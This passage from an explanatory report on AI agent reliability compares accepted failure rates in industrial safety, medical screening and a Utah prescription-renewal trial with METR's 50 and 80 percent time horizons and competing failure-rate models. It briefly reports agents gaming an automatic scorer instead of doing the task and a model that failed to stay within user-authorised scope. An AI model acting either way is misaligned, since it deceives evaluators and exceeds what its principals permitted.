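| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has 8,760 hours. If a system gets one demand a year and fails on one in ten, it fails dangerously about once every 88,000 hours, which is close to the SIL 1 limit in the other column.

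The level a system needs depends on how often danger arises as well as on how much harm it would do. Suppose the pressure in a tank gets dangerously high once in ten years, and the company will accept a burst no more than once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail on at most one demand in 500, which is SIL 2. If the pressure got that high only once a century, the system could fail on one demand in 50, which is SIL 1. Likewise, an AI agent that acts only when something else has already gone wrong can have a much higher failure rate than an agent that could cause harm with every action.

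The limits cover only dangerous failures. If the valve closes when nothing is wrong, the plant loses production but nobody gets hurt, so the closure doesn't count against the SIL. An agent that needlessly refers a case to a person makes the same kind of harmless error, though too many needless referrals would make the agent useless.

### An eye test without a doctor

Medicine has accepted much lower success rates for some delegated decisions. Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether to send the patient to an eye specialist. It was the first device the FDA allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

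*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Expert graders at a separate reading centre used more detailed images to judge who had the disease. Before the trial, the researchers set targets of 85 percent for sensitivity, the share of people with more than mild retinopathy whom the system detects, and 82.5 percent for specificity, the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears.

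IDx-DR beat both. By the FDA's count, it detected 173 of 198 people with the disease (87.4 percent) and cleared 556 of 621 people without it (89.5 percent). The 25 people it missed made up about one in 23 of the 581 it cleared. The published paper gives slightly different rates, 87.2 percent for detecting the disease and 90.7 percent for clearing people without it.

These rates are far below 99 percent, but neither kind of error usually does much harm. A false alarm sends a healthy person to a specialist, who finds nothing wrong. A miss is more serious, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, and patients who test negative are told to come back in 12 months. If misses in successive years were independent, only about one in 60 patients with the disease would be missed twice. The true figure is probably higher, because the software may miss the same faint signs again.

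The acceptable failure rate also depends on what would happen without the test. The FDA said that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. If half of 200 people with retinopathy saw a specialist who never missed a case, the specialists would find 100 cases. If all 200 took the IDx-DR test at their regular clinic, it would find about 175. The test doesn't have this advantage for patients who would have seen the specialist anyway, so the case for accepting its lower success rate depends on reaching people whom nobody would otherwise examine.

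The FDA also said that clinics should not use the device on the patients at highest risk, such as people who have symptoms like persistent vision loss or floaters, or who have already been diagnosed with advanced retinopathy. When the photographs are too poor to judge, the software gives no result and someone has to retake them or refer the patient.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a trial in which an AI system takes part in renewing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). These include high blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease, according to Medical Economics (2026). The state described the program as the first in the country to let an AI system legally participate in such decisions. Doctronic, a health technology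 company, runs the system under a 12-month agreement that relaxes some of the usual rules.

Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its own system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. Agreement with physicians is not a success rate, because the physician may be the one who is wrong when they disagree, and both can be wrong when neither knows, for example, that another doctor has just found kidney damage that makes the drug unsafe. A treatment plan also involves more than deciding whether to renew an existing prescription, so the figure doesn't directly measure performance on the delegated task.

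If every disagreement counts as an error by the AI, 99 percent agreement would fall short of 99.5 percent, the lower rate in the earlier prescription example. But a wrong renewal should do serious harm less often than that example assumed, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it.

Utah has designed its trial of Doctronic's prescription-renewal AI to limit the harm from errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the system renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed provider has prescribed the drug before. The system may not issue new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled or addictive drugs. These limits exclude many of the tasks where errors would do the most harm, so a higher error rate is acceptable in the remaining work.

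The trial has three phases, and in the first a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. About three months after the tool went live, the office said the trial was still in Phase 1. At that point the system was assisting practitioners, and nobody had yet fully delegated a renewal to it. The state had nevertheless referred to autonomous AI in its January announcement, and Medical Economics had reported that the system could approve some renewals without a physician's sign-off.

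In the same update, the office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic itself had analysed the cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and graded them as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. These grades do not measure how often the disagreements happened. The office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about performance. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most of those measurements to the later phases.

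On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the trial. The state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require that the system have access to a patient's existing health records from an in-person provider. The office weighed the benefits of access against how much information clinicians across the country usually have when they renew a prescription. Holding the AI to what clinicians usually have would be a fair comparison, but it would leave in place any errors that clinicians make because they lack the records.

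### How often people make mistakes

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous sites have published tables of human error rates, which can be used to compare an agent with the person it would replace. One widely used method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s. An assessor picks the description that best fits the task and reads off a starting probability of error.

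| Kind of task in HEART | Probability of error per task |
|---|---|
| Completely unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 9% |
| Routine and well practised, done quickly, needing little skill | 2% |
| Returning a system to its normal state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3% |
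| Completely familiar, done by a highly trained and motivated person with time to correct errors | 0.04% |

The assessor then adjusts for bad conditions. A severe shortage of time can multiply the probability of error by up to 11. If the assessor judges that a worker faces half of that effect, the multiplier is 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.5, or 6. A routine task's chance of error then rises from 2 percent to 12 percent. Two assessors can easily choose different descriptions and weights, so the results are rough.

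Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for American nuclear plants, sets out a more detailed method called THERP. It breaks a job into small steps and assigns each a probability of error. A worker who ticks off each item on a short written list is assumed to skip a given item about once in 1,000 times. If the list is long and the worker doesn't tick off items, the figure is about once in 100.

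Measured rates for professionals fall in the same range. For *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies* (Flynn, Barker and Carnahan, 2003), observers checked 4,481 prescriptions filled by American pharmacies and found 77 errors, an accuracy of 98.3 percent. Five of the errors, or about one per 900 prescriptions, were clinically important. An agent with 99 percent accuracy would make fewer errors than these pharmacies, though not necessarily fewer serious ones.

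Even the best worker in HEART errs about once in 2,500 tasks, far more often than once in a billion. Aviation and other safety-critical industries use warnings, procedures and backups to get reliable results from people who make mistakes. Replacing one of those people with an equally reliable AI agent keeps the system as safe as before only if the same safeguards would catch the agent's mistakes.

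The FAA, unlike some regulators, does not consider it feasible to put a probability on flight crew errors. It asks manufacturers to verify that the crew will get a warning and recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to do what is needed in time. If the crew can't, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

### Rules and decisions without a number

The European Union's AI Act also sets no numerical failure rate. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in its instructions for use. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires providers to test a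 system against probability thresholds that suit its purpose, but providers choose those thresholds themselves before testing.

The AI Act covers both hiring software and medical devices, so it could hardly set one figure for everything. The aviation rule has no figure either. It requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the one-in-a-billion figure appears only in guidance, which the FAA says isn't legally binding. Technical standards could eventually supply figures under the AI Act, as that guidance does in aviation. Until they do, a provider that sets an easy threshold and meets it may be hard to challenge.

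The FAA exempts certain emergency-exit and evacuation equipment from its limits on failure probability because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the chance of a failure mattering. It requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead. Regulators could do the same for AI agents in work too varied to test representatively, for example by requiring spending limits or backups.

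Two AI developers made judgements about reliability in 2026 without giving a number. Anthropic said that frontier models, the most capable ones available, were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. This judgement is easy to accept without a threshold. A mistaken attack is irreversible and can kill several people, which would put it in the FAA's worst class of failure, and nobody has shown that a language model comes close to the reliability required for that class.

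Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. Pan and colleagues treat such behaviour as a separate kind of failure from an ordinary mistake, and recommend limiting an agent's permissions as strictly as those of an untrusted account. Failures of scope make the break-even calculation especially difficult. An operator can estimate the cost of a botched refund, but if the refund agent may do something other than refunds, the possible loss has no clear upper limit. The calculation is harder still for a developer releasing a general-purpose model, who doesn't know what tasks people will give the model.

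### What the limits have in common

Where fields do set numbers, they look very different at first.

| Limit or target | Highest acceptable failure rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Each catastrophic aircraft failure | About 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour |
| SIL 4, continuous use | 1 in 100 million | Hour |
| SIL 4, rare use | 1 in 10,000 | Demand |
| SIL 1, rare use | 1 in 10 | Demand |
| IDx-DR, missed disease | 15% | Person with the disease |
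| IDx-DR, false alarm | 17.5% | Person without the disease |

These fields set their accepted failure rates largely by how severe a failure would be, rather than by a general standard of how reliable a machine should be. Aviation explicitly ties the accepted rate to severity. Industrial engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) after estimating how bad an accident would be and how often the danger would arise. The IDx-DR targets are loose because most of its errors lead to an unnecessary appointment or a delayed diagnosis.

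The limits also apply to the whole system in use. A SIL covers everything from the pressure sensor to the valve. If the valve sticks once in 50 demands, the shutdown system can't reach SIL 2, even with perfect software. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with a particular camera. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes before took the trial's photographs, so its results include the effects of the camera and its users. Rushby explains that aviation authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

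Pan and colleagues give an example of why this matters for AI. An AI assistant for maintenance workers retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although no component seems to have failed when examined alone. The model would probably have scored full marks on a test, because it summarised the document correctly. To compare an agent with any of the limits in the table, its operator would need the failure rate of the whole system (the model, its documents, tools, permissions and human reviewers) on its actual work.

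## How the 50 and 80 percent time horizons are measured

Few operators have such a figure for their own agents. People discussing what agents can do alone often rely instead on METR's time horizons, which estimate the length of task an agent can complete 50 or 80 percent of the time. Of the five tasks priced earlier, only drafting code for a programmer to review breaks even at these success rates.

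### Timing people and running agents

The test suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take 20 to 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. A task must also be a single coherent job. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

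To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

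METR times people who have never seen the project before. It compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and says that its times probably overstate how long an expert would take in their everyday job. If a job takes a firm's own staff two hours, the firm should therefore look for an agent with a horizon longer than two hours.

Each agent then attempts every task several times. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, wrote in a March 2026 note for the organization that eight attempts is typical, while METR's website now describes six. The agent works with software tools until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Human reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task. The agent's working time isn't part of the calculation. Agents are usually several times faster than people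 on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If t is the length of a task, the agent's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The curve has two parameters, h and β. The first, h, is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success, because t/h is then 1 and p is one half. The second, β, is the slope, which controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure are (t/h)^β to 1, so doubling the length of a task doubles the odds of failure when β is 1 and quadruples them when β is 2.

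Solving for t gives the horizon at any chosen success rate:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For p = 50 percent, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h, whatever the slope. For p = 80 percent, the bracket equals one quarter, and the slope makes a large difference. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours could have any of these 80 percent horizons:

| Slope (β) | 80% horizon | Share of the 50% horizon |
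|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 minutes | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1 hour | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2 hours | 1/2 |

METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are variations on each other, so METR groups all tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks has as much influence as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR draws families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, refits the curve, and repeats this many times.

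An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50 percent horizon. METR examined the results of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 always completes could safely delegate them, even though its average success rate on tasks of that length is only about 50 percent.

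### How far apart the two horizons are

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | About 1 hour | About 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), older suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At least 4 |

These are all Anthropic models. The 80 percent figure for Opus 4.6 comes from a correction Barry calculated, and the writer Ramez Naam read the one for Mythos Preview off METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, because its 228-task suite has too few tasks that long. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. The 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and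 Thomas Kwa wrote in his METR note that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

METR describes the trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons as very similar. METR (2026) reported that the 50 percent horizon on the same suite has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the 80 percent horizon grows at the same pace, it reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50 percent horizon does. With a fourfold gap between them, that delay is two doublings, or about nine months. With an elevenfold gap, it is about 15 months. An operator who needs 80 percent success on four-hour tasks would therefore wait roughly a year after agents reach 50 percent success on them.

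Individual models depart from this pattern. When METR measured Opus 4.5, the model's 50 percent horizon was the longest METR had published, but its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR explained that Opus 4.5 did especially well on longer tasks, which made its curve flatter. Its record 50 percent horizon was therefore of little use in choosing a model for half-hour jobs, though the five-minute difference at 80 percent is also far too small to base a choice on.

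### Why the 80 percent figure is fragile

METR calculates the 80 percent horizon from the same h and β as the 50 percent horizon instead of measuring it separately, and Kwa describes it as "kind of an afterthought". With only two parameters, the curve can't fit an agent's results on short and long tasks independently. If an agent improves on very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the fitted curve flattens, and the agent's 80 percent horizon can get shorter.

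Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. Barry tested this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. But its 50 percent horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

A mistake in METR's calculation had a similar effect. Until March 2026, its software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting the mistake cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and generally lengthened the 80 percent horizons.

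Barry then fitted the data in eleven other ways. In some he kept the logistic curve but gave every agent the same slope, or capped the success rate at 99.5 percent so that a rare slip on an easy task would matter less. In others he used curves of a different shape, or averaged the results of tasks of similar length without assuming a curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives shortened the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and lengthened the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent, so the usual method tends to exaggerate the gap between the two horizons.

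To compare the methods, Barry removed one family of tasks at a time, refitted each curve and used it to predict the missing results. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, so the ratio falls from ten to about five. But a shared slope forces the ratio to be the same for every agent. This makes the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at the same rate, so the fit can't be used to test whether they actually do.

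The choice of tasks affects the measured horizon even more than the choice of curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's older suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons were passing through in 2025. When METR moved to a larger suite, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, while the horizons of two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

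Barry also left out the 15 percent of tasks that are public, since a developer could have trained on them. Without them, the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon fell to about 51 minutes. Almost all of the drop in the 50 percent horizon came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine. If so, the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

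Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. Barry estimates that four out of five individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert guesses within a factor of four. These errors weaken the measured relationship between task length and success, which tends to make the 80 percent horizon too short. They can also make the 50 percent horizon too long for the best models. Barry estimated the effect by adding more random error to the times, measuring the change in the horizons, and extrapolating back to no error. This correction shortened Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 36 percent and lengthened its 80 percent horizon by 9 percent. He warns against relying on those exact figures, because adding the same amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the 50 percent horizon.

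The rate of growth is much less sensitive to the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked those times in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when failed human attempts counted as evidence that a task was longer than METR had recorded. METR's data are therefore better for estimating how fast agents improve than for deciding whether a particular agent can do a 30-minute job four times out of five.

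### Whether the 80 percent horizons are ten times too long

Most of these corrections lengthen the 80 percent horizon, but Jonas Moss argued for a much larger one that shortens it. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), he reanalysed METR's results with item response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In his model, two tasks that both take a person an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI.

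This variation allows two definitions of an 80 percent horizon. Moss's "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. His "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80 percent of tasks of that length picked at random. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on seven out of ten one-hour tasks and 20 percent of the time on the other three, which are unusually hard. It does well on a typical one-hour task, but its success rate on a random one is 69 percent. An operator who can't recognise the hard tasks in advance should expect that lower rate, so the marginal horizon is the useful one for delegation.

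Moss calculated a typical horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15 minutes. He estimated the marginal horizon of the best models at roughly 6 minutes. He believed that METR's method gave something close to the typical horizon, so he concluded that its 80 percent figures were about ten times too long.

Kwa and Barry disputed this in the comments. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones, so the curve already averages over differences in difficulty. Kwa added that METR couldn't have calculated the typical horizon, because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. Moss agreed that he had described METR's method wrongly, but doubted that its result matched the marginal horizon either.

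Barry had built a similar model using the marginal definition, and his 80 percent horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the tasks with guessed lengths explained the disagreement. If an expert guesses that a ten-hour task takes two hours, the task will look far too hard for its length, and Moss's model treats that error as a real difference in difficulty. Barry modelled the tasks with guessed lengths separately. These lengths matter most for the longest tasks, and he recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest had human times. Moss agreed that this could account for his own shorter horizons, and said that estimates at 80 percent currently depend heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions.

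Barry's later work makes a tenfold error look unlikely. One of his eleven methods estimates success at each length mainly from tasks of similar length, whether hard or easy, which is close to Moss's marginal definition. It gives Opus 4.6 an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost the same as the figure from METR's curve. Opus 4.6 is newer than the models Moss analysed, but if agents really succeeded on fewer than 80 percent of random six-minute tasks, this method should have given a much lower figure.

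Moss also found that such an error would matter less for forecasts than for present decisions. If progress continues at a steady exponential rate, his model predicts that agents will reach 80 percent success on month-long tasks in February 2029 by the typical definition and 20 months later, in October 2030, by the marginal one. An operator deciding what to delegate today would have to rule out most of the jobs under consideration if the horizon were six minutes rather than one hour.

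### When longer tasks are no harder

METR's curve also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their model gives each task its own difficulty and lets the average difficulty follow a flexible curve as tasks get longer. This curve is the same for every AI system, and the model allows tasks in the same family to have similar difficulty.

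The fitted curve is close to METR's straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes people longer is hardly any harder for an AI. On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, the model was better than the shared-slope logistic curve at predicting results on task families left out of the fitting. The improvement came largely from AI systems of the GPT-4 era, whose 50 percent horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

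The flat stretch still complicates the 80 percent figures because several fall inside it, including the 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. Suppose the success rate were constant across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. An agent that succeeded on 81 percent of those tasks would have an 80 percent horizon of at least 30 minutes, while one that succeeded on 79 percent would have a horizon of 2 minutes or less. The horizons would differ by a factor of at least 15, but an operator who gave both agents ten-minute jobs would barely notice a difference.

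Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. If they were independent, the shared-slope curve implies that an AI's attempts at a given task would all pass or all fail about 60 percent of the time. The actual figure was 83 percent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks, and METR's many thousands of runs determine the curve less precisely than the same number of independent runs would.

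### Comparing agents with the people METR timed

An alternative measure, which doesn't fix a success rate, is the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than the people who attempted the same tasks. A logistic curve fitted to those people's results gives them a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's, and a success rate of only 22 percent on 16-hour tasks. Their success rate falls more slowly with task length than GPT-5's does, so although GPT-5 is more reliable on short tasks, people overtake it at about four and a half hours. At that length both fail equally often, so the agent is the better choice if it costs less.

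The crossing point is extremely sensitive to the measured success rates when the two curves have similar slopes. For Claude Opus 4.5 the slopes were almost identical, and the calculated crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. That figure is not a credible forecast, because none of the tasks behind it took people more than 30 hours and both curves are close to zero long before they cross. If people had succeeded on 50 percent of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, the crossing point would have been 35.9 minutes.

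The higher human rate is easy to believe because METR asked people to work as fast as they could, and according to Kwa they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. A company's own engineers, who know the code and have to work with the result, would probably do better. A company could find this measure useful if it tested its own staff on its own tasks, but METR's data can't support a figure for people in general.

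### Horizons on real work

A time horizon applies only to work similar to the tasks used to measure it. Kwa reports that METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

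*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

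Figures from inside AI companies show everyday work more directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in the year, could complete 16-hour tasks at least half the time.

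Naam estimates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He calculates that a common way of predicting METR horizons from a model's general benchmark scores gives 80 percent horizons 33 times longer than his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his estimate for Google.

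Part of that gap comes from whose work is timed. Naam notes that an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so a task that METR would record as 160 minutes might count as 16 minutes inside a company. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. The rest could come from messier work or from errors in the prediction, since Naam compares the companies' figures with extrapolated horizons rather than horizons METR measured on the same models.

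METR's formula gives a rough check on Naam's estimate. If the OpenAI tasks in the two groups are treated as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, the March success rates imply a 50 percent horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 13 minutes. The October rates imply about 2 hours 13 minutes and 16 minutes. On this calculation, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80 percent horizon hardly grew, which would not fit the pattern in METR's data.

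The calculation is too sensitive to small changes in the rates to prove that. Moving each October rate one point from its published figure would put the 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes (with rates of 47 and 34 percent) or 9 minutes (with 45 and 36 percent), while the 50 percent horizon would stay between about 2 hours and 2 hours 25 minutes. Naam, who worked from more detailed data, also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. A few months of data from one company aren't conclusive, but an operator shouldn't assume that reliability on real work will improve as fast as the 50 percent horizon does.

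OpenAI's results also vary widely by type of work. Its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. A company that delegated only the monitoring couldn't have predicted its success rate of about four in five from a time horizon for research tasks in general.

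## What rival failure models imply for 99 percent reliability

Three of the five tasks priced earlier, the tax return, the database change and the prescription, need success rates of 97.1 to 99.9 percent. METR publishes no time horizons for success rates above 80 percent. To estimate how long a task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time, an analyst has to fit a curve to the agent's results and extend it well beyond the success rates that can be estimated precisely from the data. Analysts have used three curves, each based on a different idea of how agents fail.

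### A constant chance of failure

The simplest curve comes from a researcher at the University of Oxford. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task. This chance is the hazard rate. Ord counts the minutes a skilled person would need, not the agent's running time. Success rates then fall the way radioactive material decays, halving each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount is the 50 percent horizon, h, so the chance of completing a task of length t is

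p = 0.5^(t/h).

An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25 percent chance of completing two in a row. It can therefore have an eight-hour horizon and still fail most 16-hour tasks, even if each is just two eight-hour tasks done one after the other.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about 1/69. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by ten. The formula is the same as the earlier one for a task with many steps, with minutes in place of steps.

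The formula would hold if every task consisted of many small parts, the agent had to get all of them right, and failures on different parts were independent. Ord therefore took a good fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from their own mistakes. He compared his curve with METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, although his has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his curve implies an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's 15.

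The people METR timed did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. They had a 50 percent chance of success on tasks of about an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 0.4 percent chance at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting mistakes midway. He also thought the results could simply reflect a mix of workers of unequal ability. The weaker workers' success rate would soon drop to almost nothing as tasks got longer, while the stronger ones would keep the average up.

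Newer agents fit the constant-hazard model less well than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The model predicts an 80 percent horizon about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, but in METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 it is about a tenth as long. Alexander Barry's shared-slope curve gives about a fifth for Opus 4.6, which is still below the prediction.

### A falling chance of failure

Gus Hamilton (2026) pointed out that hazards in other fields are seldom constant. People, for instance, face a high risk of death in infancy, a low one for decades, and a high one again in old age. He refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival times, in which the chance of success is

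p = exp(−(t/s)^k).

The scale, s, stretches or shrinks the curve. The shape, k, sets how the hazard changes as a task goes on. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. When k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

Hamilton estimated a shape parameter below 1 for people and for every AI model he tested. It was about 0.37 for people and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. He interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while agents make random errors throughout. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human one. He warns against making too much of this, because he was estimating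 two related numbers from limited data.

Twelve days after Hamilton's post, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because the shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model, indicating a falling hazard. A closer fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Compared with his earlier curve, a falling hazard gives agents a better chance on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon and a worse one on shorter tasks, so high reliability is further off than he had calculated.

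The result for Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord. The model had a very long 50 percent horizon and an ordinary 80 percent one, so he had expected its shape value to be close to the human one. Hamilton's estimate was instead close to those for the other agents. Ord suspected that the data for any one model were too noisy to explain the difference.

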